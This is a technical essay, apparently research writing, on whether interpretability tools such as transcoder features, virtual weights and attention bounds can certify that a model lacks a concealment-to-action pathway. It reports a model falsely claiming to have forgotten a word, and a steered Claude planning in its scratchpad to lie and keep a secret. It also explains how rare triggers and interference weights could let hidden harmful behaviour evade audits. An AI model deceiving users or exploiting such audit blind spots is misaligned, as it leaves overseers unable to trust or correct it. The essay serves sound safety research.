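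Researchers usually label a feature by running the model on a large body of text and collecting the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A person or another language model then writes a phrase that fits those passages. The virtual weight from C to S can be computed without data, but the label "concealment" may come from about twenty passages. If so, the claim "concealment has little direct effect on sending" still depends on examples and is only as general as that label.

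A label can fail because the feature also fires on things the label doesn't describe. Templeton and colleagues checked four features with simple meanings by having Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each fitted the label. Strong activations nearly always fitted, and weak ones fitted less well. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A claim about all inputs has to cover these weak activations too.

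The feature can also fail to fire on texts that fit its label. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge feature fires on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages. Such failures are a particular problem for a bound on C, because the bound doesn't cover cases of concealment where C doesn't fire.

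Two-digit addition is a rare case where researchers could check labels against every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues plotted how strongly each feature fires on all 10,000 addition prompts. The plots describe the features completely on those prompts, though not on other texts. They revealed numerous mistakes in labels the team had written from ordinary examples. One feature that looked like "the sum ends in 5" actually fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. All such sums end in 5, so the examples fitted both labels. Distinguishing the labels requires a prompt such as 7 + 8, where the sum ends in 5 but the numbers don't end in 6 and 9. The team also had trouble telling whether a feature responds to only a few inputs or merely seems to because those inputs are common in the dataset.

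Nobody can draw such a grid for concealment. Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse for the dozens of slightly different features related to refusing requests.

Even an accurate label can mislead readers about what the model is doing. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, secrecy and "treacherous turns" in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from them, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. The texts that activate the "treacherous turns" feature most strongly include complaints about companies that introduce advertising once they dominate a market.

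Forcing a feature to fire gives some evidence of what it does. When the researchers held a secrecy feature at five times its highest observed activation, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. So the feature can push the model towards secrecy, at least at that strength. The experiment doesn't show that the feature is active whenever the model hides something without this intervention.

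In another test, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it falsely claimed that it had. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. When they held the feature at twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. An auditor who examined only the features with "deception" in their labels would have missed it.

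### Labels read from the weights

Labels might not depend on examples if they also came from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues worked largely this way on the semicolon-in-citations feature described earlier. Their first step, which they call de-embedding, is to score every token against a feature's encoder vector.

That feature was one of nine that they tried to identify without seeing any text. They count five as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one of the successes, they correctly guessed that the feature was largely uninterpretable and sometimes fired on Cyrillic text.

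The misses include a label that was too narrow and one that was too broad. The researchers thought one feature was about biology, but it also fires on chemistry, psychology and economics. They thought another covered past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but it fires only on forms of "caught". Its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When they replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the two values became 16.45 and 9.00. This removed much of the distinction, so even a perfect reading of the transcoders' weights would have poorly described when the feature fires in the original model.

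These studies took a lot of investigation. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) automated the approach with WeightLens, which needs neither a dataset nor a language model to write the labels. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that a connection in the weights is meaningful only if it is far stronger than most others. The second is that if the weights strongly link a token to a feature, and the token reflects the feature's real function, the feature should fire on that token in any context, even when the token appears alone.

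WeightLens goes through the model layer by layer. It scores every token against a feature's encoder vector and keeps those whose scores stand out by at least 4 standard deviations in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It also finds earlier features whose virtual weights stand out by at least 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens from their labels to the candidates. It then runs each candidate through the model on its own and keeps the token in the label if the feature fires.

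The check is necessary because many meaningless connections pass the threshold. If virtual weights followed a bell curve, about 22 of the roughly 16,000 features in each earlier layer of the Gemma transcoders would pass by chance. Token scores can be just as misleading. For a Gemma feature that fires on the word "all", the highest-scoring tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The feature gets much of its input from an earlier "all" feature, which WeightLens can find through the virtual weight between them.

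WeightLens produced a validated label for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared its labels with activation-based labels on about 250 features per layer in Gemma, using a language model as the judge. Texts written to match the WeightLens labels activated the features at least as reliably as texts written to match the activation-based labels, but the activation-based labels covered more of what the features fire on. WeightLens's weaker coverage is a serious problem for a safety claim, because a label can be correct about several tokens and still leave out the feature's main use.

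One Gemma feature, for example, fires on code that draws charts and on the word "receptor". An earlier feature for words such as "plots" is strongly connected to the Gemma feature, which fits the code, but "plots" doesn't activate the Gemma feature on its own. WeightLens therefore drops the chart-related tokens and keeps "receptor", which passes the check. The check can also be wrong about tokens it keeps, because a token that activates a feature on its own might not do so in every sentence.

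WeightLens fails mainly on features that depend on context. These are common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where the share of validated labels drops. The researchers suggest that the drop is partly due to how the two models encode word positions, since GPT-2 doesn't show it. Labels based on activations also tend to be poor for the features that WeightLens can't label, so using them instead doesn't solve the problem.

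A concealment feature would probably have to combine several words through attention, because in a sentence like "Let's not mention this to her until Friday", no single word means concealment. For such features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues offer a companion method, CircuitLens, which traces what made a feature fire on particular texts and groups the texts by cause. In layer 7 of Gemma, it found an average of 4.5 groups per feature, which suggests that many features there need more than one label. But CircuitLens works from a dataset, so its labels again depend on examples.

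The weights into context-dependent features are also especially noisy. One of the strongest connections into a late-layer Gemma feature for insects that live on plants, mostly larvae, comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. The single-token check can remove "FAQ" from the label, but the connection stays in the feature graph.

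## Dealing with interference between features

The connection from the FAQ feature to the feature for plant-eating insects may do nothing useful in Gemma. Researchers call such connections interference weights, and they arise because features overlap. They are a problem for a claim about all inputs because a connection that has no effect on ordinary text might still affect how the model processes some unusual text.

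### Why unrelated features have non-zero weights

Three features can share two dimensions, for example with directions of length 1 at 120° to one another. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If a later layer reads along the same three directions, each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to its own counterpart and −0.5 to the other two, even if the features represent unrelated properties.

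Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show why a network can tolerate overlap. When one feature fires at strength *t*, the three readings are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the recovery is exact. But if all three features fire equally, their directions add up to zero, and no readout can distinguish this case from a text on which none of them fires. Texts on which all three fire equally may be rare, but a claim about all inputs has to cover them.

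A cleverer arrangement can't remove the overlap. For *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, where *d* is larger than *m*,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d\,(d-m)}{m}$$

The table of dot products between *d* unit-length feature vectors in *m* dimensions has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to *d*. At most *m* of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least *d*²/*m*. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the table's squared entries. The diagonal contributes *d* to that sum, so the squared overlaps off the diagonal add up to at least *d*²/*m* − *d*. For five features in two dimensions, this minimum is 7.5, which a regular pentagon reaches.

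Dividing by the number of pairs gives a typical size for the overlap. When *d* is much larger than *m*, the root mean square overlap is at least about 1/√*m*, which is 1/64 ≈ 0.016 in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions overlap by about the same amount. The invented virtual weight from C (concealment) to S (the send command) is 0.02, so its size alone gives little reason to think it does anything.

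Transcoders read and write along different directions, which gives training more freedom, but every virtual weight still passes through the *m* dimensions of the residual stream. The matrix of virtual weights between two layers therefore has rank at most *m*. A matrix that connects each of *d* features only to its own counterpart has rank *d*, so no choice of encoder and decoder vectors can produce it when *d* is greater than *m*.

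Some overlap between features is useful. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that each one strengthens the reading of the others. An overlap between "concealment" and "secrecy" might help a model in this way. To find the interference weights, researchers therefore need a way to test what each weight does.

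### Toy models with a known answer

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, built small networks for which they knew the right connections in advance. The first one compresses 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and reads them out again:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}W x + b)$$

The task is to copy the input, so each feature needs a connection only to itself. The virtual weights are the entries of $U = W^TW$. In two versions of the model, trained from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

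In real models, useful weights and interference weights can have the same size. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) had seen this in a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text. To reproduce it, Olah and colleagues replaced copying with a random calculation, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, and trained a network to imitate it through a bottleneck:

$$h = W_{down}\,x, \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{up}\,h + b)$$

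This network has 128 features and 16 dimensions. The matrix *A* consists of eight blocks of 16 features. About a tenth of the entries inside each block are non-zero, so only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections are real. In the trained network, the real weights and the interference weights overlapped heavily in size. An auditor who discarded every weight below a cut-off would lose real connections and keep false ones.

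Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight and its ideal value, roughly the value training would find if every pair of features had its own free weight. The second is based on how removing a single weight changes the network's loss, its average prediction error. The weight is real if the loss rises and interference otherwise. If a weight should be 1 but the bottleneck has shrunk it to 0.6, it contains −0.4 of interference under the first definition but is a real weight under the second.

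Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply. A transcoder with 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of feature pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that they may eventually need billions of features. So they also tried substitutes that are easier to compute, such as the size of the weight or how often its two features fire together. These looked much more promising when the researchers measured how much the selected weights lowered the loss rather than how many real weights they had found. Measuring the loss is a sensible way to judge an explanation of ordinary behaviour, but it is less reassuring for safety, because a connection that matters on one text in ten million has almost no effect on the average loss.

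*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a better filter, which learns a score for every weight. Each training step picks a random number *k*, keeps roughly the *k* highest-scoring weights, suppresses the others, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. On a replication of the second toy model, this method and a gradient-based one found the real weights far more accurately than the substitutes that need less computation. (Arora and colleagues had to hold the first matrix at random values to reproduce the original's behaviour.) After the learned filter removed the worst interference weights, the network had a lower loss than the complete network. The filtered graph therefore describes a better network than the one training produced, which is the one a developer would deploy.

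### A trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and they analysed it using a transcoder with 4,096 features. Because the model has no normalisation, each of its roughly 331 million virtual weights is exactly a product of fixed matrices.

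The researchers measured two things about a weight. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. For a weight *w* from a source with activation *s* to the score of a token *j*, which the model predicts with probability $p_j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

where the average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. This estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, with and without the weight. A large weight scores low if token *j* is never plausible when the source is active.

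Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 - p_j\,(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\right]$$

Here *t* is the next token, and the last term applies only when *t* is *j*. If *w* is positive and *j* is never the next token, only the logarithm remains, and it is always negative, so the weight can only be harmful.

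The model contains weights like this. One of its training texts includes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the token "IN" comes before a final "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is harmful, but it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model push the score of "utions" down. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, the weight to "T" came first and the weight to "E" second.

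The full prediction also depends on contributions that make little sense individually. The direct path from the input scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts the correct "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

Some large weights are helpful, such as the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text, which lead to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But the largest weights of a feature for word endings in French and other European languages lead to Arabic script. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Effectiveness separates them better than size does, since the most effective weights are nearly all helpful, but the two kinds are still mixed in the middle of the range.

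Many weights have little effect on the loss. The full model's loss on unseen text was 3.38 nats. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised it by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But performance was much worse when only 1% of the weights remained, which is about as many weights as the original model has parameters.

To see how far a perfect filter could go, the researchers estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. They found that 47.6% were helpful on average, which would mean about 158 million helpful weights in the whole model. Most help only slightly, and an estimated 2.4% of all weights provide 90% of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters, and keeping 99% of the benefit takes about 45 million. Turner and colleagues conclude that improving the features would do more to make the graph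 readable than improving the filter. Other researchers train transcoders to have few connections from the start.

The small increase in loss from pruning is also an average. An increase of 0.01 nats could come from a tiny change on every token, or from no change on 999 tokens and an increase of 10 nats on the thousandth.

Larger models also show signs of interference. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features of an 18-layer model and checked which of their connections joined features that fired together at least once in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that never fired together. They note that they may have missed the tokens on which these connections matter. If tokens are treated as independent draws, the 3/N rule shows only that two features that never fired together in 150 million tokens probably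 do so on fewer than one in 50 million.

### Restricting the domain

One remedy is to study a narrow task and ignore features not involved in it. Ameisen and colleagues did this by graphing only the features active on two-digit addition prompts. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these prompts. They form about 4 million pairs, compared with some 50 trillion for the 10 million features of the whole transcoder.

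Most of the connections that remained made sense. Features for particular numbers feed features for combinations of final digits, and these feed features for the sum. For example, a feature for answers that end in 5 receives input from the 6-and-9 feature described earlier and from a 7-and-8 feature. The graph therefore describes a general method, and the attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows only part of it.

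The approach has also given readable results on a subject closer to safety. In companion work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the global inputs to features for harmful requests included features for many specific kinds of harm.

But a graph restricted in this way supports claims only about its domain. For addition, anyone who wants a guarantee about the answers can run all 10,000 prompts, so the graph is useful for explaining how the model gets them. Nobody can list every text on which a model might issue a send command, so an auditor would have to choose features using a sample of texts and would probably miss a feature that fires only on an attacker's odd phrase.

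### Weighting connections by co-activation

The other remedy keeps the whole domain but multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly its source fires when its target is active. Ameisen and colleagues use two versions. For a source feature *i* with activation $a_i$, a target *j* with activation $a_j$ and a virtual weight $V_{ij}$, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\right] V_{ij}$$

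This is the average direct contribution from *i* to *j*, counting only tokens on which *j* fires. Weak activations often don't fit a feature's label, so the target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more importance to tokens on which the target fires strongly:

$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\, a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

The small invented network with three dimensions, where the weight from C to S was 0.5, illustrates these formulas. We keep the four texts from the earlier table and add a fifth, in which the user asks for a message and then cancels it. On this text, the request feature R fires at 3, and a cancellation feature N, which has a virtual weight of −4 to S, fires at 2. S has a bias of −3, so its pre-activation is 6 − 8 − 3 = −5 and it stays off. We also add a baking feature B, which has a virtual weight of 5 to S but doesn't fire on any of the five texts.

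| Source feature | Virtual weight to S | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (baking) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| N (cancellation) | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| R (request) | 2 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| C (concealment) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Baking ranks first by raw weight, and both corrections remove it. In a real case, a feature that makes the 18-layer model say the name of a game had large virtual weights to many apparently unrelated features. Sorting by TWERA filtered out many of these features and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

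However, TWERA changes more than the interference. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores because their features often fire strongly together. The ranking then mostly reflects the data rather than the weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also object that TWERA can differ greatly from the transcoder's weights and depends on the dataset used to measure co-activation. A different dataset would therefore give a different graph of the same model.

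### Connections that keep a feature off

Both formulas also gave zero to N, the cancellation feature, although only N kept S from firing on the fifth text. A feature that reliably switches another one off never fires together with it, so a filter based on co-activation treats the connection as noise. Ameisen and colleagues describe such a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people and things suppress features for "can't answer". A graph without those connections can't show why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

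An upper limit on S must account for negative weights because, although a negative direct contribution can only lower S, two inhibitory connections in a row can raise it. Suppose a guard feature G fires at 4 whenever the user hasn't approved a message, with a virtual weight of −1 to S, and C has a virtual weight of −1 to G. When C fires at 5, G's pre-activation falls to −1 and G switches off. S's pre-activation then rises by 4, which contradicts the claim that C can change it by at most 3. If C always suppresses G and G always suppresses S, the features in each pair never fire together, so ERA and TWERA give both connections a score of zero. The filtered graph would then contain no path from concealment to sending.

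This particular fault can be repaired. For weights that lead to features, Turner and colleagues calculate what the target's activation would have been without the weight:

$$\Delta f = f - \mathrm{JumpReLU}(f_{pre} - s\,w)$$

On the fifth text, S has a pre-activation of −5, to which N contributes −8, and an activation of 0. With a plain ReLU, removing N's contribution would raise the activation to 3, so Δ*f* is −3 and N's connection counts.

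In the tiny language model, this measure explained a feature that fires on line breaks in blocks of code. Position in the text has little effect on the feature, even though its largest positive input weights come from token positions, because attention brings in position signals that almost exactly cancel the direct ones. The most helpful weights include strong negative ones from other kinds of white space. These stop the feature from firing on those tokens, which receive about as much input through attention as line breaks do.

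The repaired measure still needs texts on which the source feature fires. If no text in the dataset contains a cancelled request, N's connection scores zero again.

### Keeping every connection

An auditor who doesn't want to depend on a dataset has to keep all the weights and add up the effects they could have together. In the larger invented network, which has 4,096 dimensions, the claim is that removing C changes S's pre-activation by at most 3. The direct route can account for 1.28 of that, but C can also act through features in the second layer.

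Suppose that 235 second-layer features are active, and that each has a virtual weight of 0.02 from C and another of 0.02 to S. That is the average number active per token in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. C fires at 64 at most, so removing it changes each intermediate feature's pre-activation by up to 64 × 0.02 = 1.28. A plain ReLU never enlarges a change, so the activation also changes by at most 1.28, and the effect on S is at most 1.28 × 0.02 = 0.0256. For all of them together,

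$$235 \times 0.0256 \approx 6.0$$

which is twice the limit before the direct route is even included. The 1.72 that the direct route leaves over is enough for only 67 such features. Each of these weights is hardly larger than the overlap between random directions, so someone reading the graph would probably dismiss every one of them.

On most texts the total would be far smaller. If each contribution is as likely to lower S as to raise it, 235 of them typically add up to about √235 × 0.0256 ≈ 0.4. The bound is larger because it has to allow for a text on which they all change S in the same direction.

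The bound of 6.0 isn't guaranteed either, because 235 is the average number of active features and some texts activate more. The sparsity penalty discourages this during training but doesn't limit the number of active features afterwards. If all 32,768 features in one layer of the public Llama transcoder had these weights and could be active together, the same sum would be about 839. A transcoder that allows only a fixed number of active features has a maximum, but removing C could then change which other features are active.

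More layers make the total grow quickly. At each layer between C and S, a path either skips the layer or passes through one of its active features. With *k* active features in each of *L* intermediate layers, and a weight *w* between every connected pair, the paths together multiply C's activation by at most

$$w\,(1 + k\,w)^{L}$$

If C is in the first of 16 layers and S in the last, *L* is 14. Spreading 235 active features evenly over the 16 layers gives about 15 in each, and the effect on S can reach 64 × 0.02 × 1.3¹⁴ ≈ 50.

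All of these sums rely on a small change in a ReLU's input causing only a small change in its output. A JumpReLU can turn a small change into a large one, as with feature M earlier. If all 235 features have a threshold of 5 and would be just below it without C, a small push from C makes each of them add at least 0.1 to S, for a total of at least 23.5. This could happen even if C's weights to them were 200 times smaller, at 0.0001, because C could still add 0.0064 to each feature's input. The auditor would also have to show that few features can be that close to their thresholds at once.

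### Removing connections

The alternative is to remove the interference and make claims about what is left. If the auditor removes the weights that seem to do nothing, a missing pathway is more informative, but the claim covers only inputs like the ones used to decide what to remove. If the auditor instead keeps every weight, almost every pathway is present, and the many individually negligible connections add up to more than any useful limit.

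Effectiveness, helpfulness, ERA and TWERA are all averages over a dataset. The odd phrase from the earlier example, which occurs once in a billion tokens and makes a model misbehave, would have about a 58% chance of being absent from the 537 million tokens that Turner and colleagues used. If it were absent, any connection that matters only after that phrase would have an effectiveness of zero and be among the first removed.

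The interference is also removed only from the graph. Turner and colleagues note that deleting a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original parameters, because all virtual weights come from the same few matrices. A developer therefore can't simply remove the interference from the deployed model to make it match the filtered graph. Deploying the filtered network itself would avoid the mismatch, but that network is much larger, predicts slightly worse, and would still need the transcoder's unexplained error term to match the original closely.

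### Whether alignment can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues suggest that interference may not matter for alignment. They describe interference weights as essentially noise. These weights don't reduce the loss and often increase it, and further training would tend to remove them if every pair of features had its own weight. On this view, a consistent tendency to deceive would need connections that training had strengthened because they were useful. An auditor looking for that tendency could then ignore the interference weights.

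They think this is quite likely, or at least that interference matters much less than real weights do. But they aren't fully convinced, and they say the claim needs serious scrutiny because whether a global analysis of models is possible may depend on it.

The tests for real weights measure average loss. A model could learn a harmful response to a rare trigger from a handful of training examples. The connections behind that response would be real in the intended sense, because they are useful on those examples, but they would have almost no effect on the average loss and could easily be mistaken for noise.

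Even if the tests were perfect, an attacker could exploit interference that training never favoured. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes a possible mechanism, in which an attacker changes one feature by slightly changing all the features that overlap with it. Their interference is small on ordinary inputs but can be significant in the worst case.

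Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that have to decide which of several classes has the most evidence in the input. The networks compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the class directions overlap. Because the researchers knew these directions, they could calculate the most effective attack in advance. If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions that read out two classes, the best small change for turning class *j* into class *k* is proportional to

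$$W_e^{T}\,(w_k - w_j)$$

An automatic search for attacks, which didn't use this formula, found nearly the same changes. The cosine similarity between the predicted changes and those the search found (1 for identical directions, about 0 for random ones) was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with ninety classes in thirty. Attacks made for one network worked on another more often when the two had similar arrangements of features, with success rising from 5% to 98%. Image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output also showed the predicted pattern.

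Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, so removing interference wouldn't remove all of them. Their experiments don't involve language models or transcoder features, and an attacker who prompts a language model can choose only tokens, which allows less precise changes than adjusting pixels. But the experiments do show that a network can perform well on ordinary inputs while its interference weights give an attacker a predictable way to change its answers.

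For S, the same kind of attack wouldn't need concealment. Suppose that 235 unrelated features fire at 4, each with a virtual weight to S of either 1/64 or −1/64. With random signs, their total effect is typically about 1, too little to overcome a bias of −3. If an attacker finds a text where all 235 active features have positive weights, the total is 235 × 4/64 ≈ 14.7, and S fires even though C and R are both at zero. The weights show that such a combination is arithmetically possible, but not whether any text produces it.

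## Bounding the effects of attention and normalisation

The paths added up so far all stay at one token. C (concealment) can affect S (the send command) at a different token only through attention heads, and the size of that effect depends on the text. The claim allows S's pre-activation to change by up to 3, and the direct path leaves 1.72 of that for everything else.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

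An attention head has two parts. The query-key (QK) part determines which tokens the head reads. It gives each token *j* a score for the token *i* that the head writes to, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into attention weights:

$$q_{ij} = x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{q_{ik}}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two tokens' vectors, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. The attention weights for token *i* are never negative and add up to 1.

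The output-value (OV) part determines what the head copies from the tokens it reads, using another fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$. If C fires on some of these tokens, its share of S's pre-activation through this head is

$$\sum_j \underbrace{\alpha_{ij}\; z_C(j)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(e_S^T\, W_{OV}\, d_C)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

The fixed factor is the head's OV-mediated weight from C to S. The ordinary virtual weight, $d_C \cdot e_S$, omits the head's value and output matrices, so it can be zero even when the head strongly connects the two features.

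OV-mediated weights can be informative. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. One head in layer 9 carries the first year to the end of the prompt. They ranked layer 0 features by their OV-mediated weights through this head to the relevant layer 10 features, and the top ones included features for two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be chance, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

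### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs include the information that attention heads copy, but researchers freeze the attention weights at the values recorded on the prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still uses this method, and explains that freezing the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators removes both nonlinearities. The graph then shows what information moved between tokens, but not why a head attended to one token rather than another.

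Ameisen and colleagues give two examples where this makes the graph nearly useless. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier word "Sally", which is easy to guess, but doesn't show how the model picked out that word. In simpler models, an attention head is known to do this by looking for a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one.

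In the other example, the model is asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that fire on correct answers and showed by intervention that they affect the answer, but could only guess how these features direct attention.

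Freezing can also make a word look unimportant. In the graph for the acronym "NDAG", the word "National" has almost no influence on the output, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns. C could look harmless for the same reason. Since a frozen pattern comes from one prompt, a limit calculated from it holds only for that prompt.

### A bound for every attention pattern

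It is possible to limit what a head copies without knowing where it reads. Because the attention weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, z_C(j)$ is a weighted average of C's activations, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. So

$$|\text{C's share through the head}| \;\le\; \max_j z_C(j) \times |e_S^T\, W_{OV}\, d_C|$$

C fires at 64 at most, so if the OV-mediated weight is 0.01, the head can carry at most 64 × 0.01 = 0.64 from C to S. This bound holds for prompts of any length, even if C fires at 64 on a thousand tokens, because the head's attention weights sum to 1.

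The limit is for one head, and many heads lie between C and S. C writes to the stream in the first layer and S reads it in the third, so the attention layers of the second and third layers both come in between. If each has 96 heads with a weight of 0.01, the total is

$$192 \times 0.64 \approx 122.9$$

which is about 70 times the 1.72 that the direct route leaves over. With 32 heads per layer, the number in Llama 3.1 8B, the total would still be 41.

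Taking account of signs helps a little. If half of the 192 weights are positive and half negative, C can raise or lower S by at most 61.4, because no attention pattern turns a positive weight into a negative one. If all the signs agree, the weights would have to average less than 0.00014 in magnitude to keep the change in S within 1.72. That is more than a hundred times smaller than the overlap of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so interference alone could use up the 1.72 allowed.

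On ordinary text, the real total would probably be far below 122.9. It could reach 122.9 only if C fired at 64 on some token and all 192 heads attended only to that token. Many heads attend mostly to the first token of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. But the OV weights alone don't rule out a text on which they all attend to C's token instead.

### Redirected attention

The bound of 122.9 also leaves out part of C's influence. It limits how much of C's own output the heads copy under any one attention pattern, but removing C can change the pattern, which changes what the heads copy from other tokens.

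Suppose a head writing to token 200 divides its attention between tokens 10 and 50. Token 10 contains a request to send a message and would add 6 to S if it received all the attention. Token 50 would add nothing. Without C, their attention scores are 0 and 4, so token 10 gets 1.8% of the attention and S rises by 0.1. If C fires on token 10 and raises its score to 8, token 10 gets 98.2% and S rises by 5.9. Removing C therefore changes S by 5.8, almost twice the limit, even if C's OV-mediated weight to S is zero.

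C can redirect attention by firing on a token and making heads more likely to read from it, or by firing on the token a head writes to and changing which tokens that head reads from.

A limit that also covers redirection has to account for everything the head could copy. If the head read only one token, that token's contribution to S would be the dot product of its normalised vector with $W_{OV}^T e_S$. The normalised vector has length 64, so if $W_{OV}^T e_S$ has length 0.625, the contribution is between −40 and 40. (A random direction of length 1 would then have a typical OV-mediated weight of 0.625/64 ≈ 0.01, the value assumed above.) Any attention pattern gives a weighted average of these contributions, so changing the pattern can change S by at most 80 per head, or 15,360 for all 192 heads.

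This limit holds on every input, but it is useless for the claim. It is 125 times the limit for copying, and it is not specific to C, because the same limit of 80 would apply to a feature for baking or semicolons.

Heads can also pass information to one another. A head in the second layer can copy C's output from token 10 to token 120, and a head in the third layer can copy it from there to token 200. An average of averages is still an average, so the averaging argument still works. Each pair of heads carries at most 64 times its combined weight, $e_S^T\, W_{OV}^{(3)}\, W_{OV}^{(2)}\, d_C$. But there are 96 × 96 = 9,216 pairs, and with combined weights of only 0.0001 each, they add another 59 to the copying total. The number of routes through heads grows exponentially with depth. If S were in the last of 16 layers, there would be 97^15, or about 10^30, routes, including the one that skips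 every head.

### Normalisation

The calculations have so far fixed the denominator that divides the stream before S reads it at 1. It really varies with the text, so the virtual weight of 0.02 is fixed only up to this scale. If the denominator falls from 1 to 0.25, C's direct effect on S rises from 1.28 to

$$\frac{64 \times 0.02}{0.25} = 5.12$$

which is over the limit of 3 before attention or any other feature plays a part. Anything that C sends through a head passes through two denominators, one before the head reads it and one before S does. If both are 0.25, the head's 0.64 becomes 10.24.

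A denominator of 0.25 would mean that the stream at S has length 16. If C's decoder vector has length 1, C alone wrote a vector of length 64, so other parts of the model must have cancelled most of it. Perhaps no text makes this happen while C fires at full strength, but we can't tell from the virtual weight. Dunefsky and colleagues estimate the scale from the model's activations and use it as a constant multiplier. This is reasonable for finding circuits, but the denominators on other texts could be smaller than any in the sample.

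Many models add a small constant to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero, which also gives the denominator a minimum. With a constant of 0.00001, that minimum is about 0.003, which limits C's direct effect only to about 405.

Normalisation alone also bounds the effect, because it gives the vector that S reads a length of 64 on every input. If S's encoder vector has length 1, the dot product is always between −64 and 64, so removing C, or any other part of the model, can change S's pre-activation by at most 128. The total of 122.9 for copying is only slightly below this bound, and the total of 15,360 is far above it.

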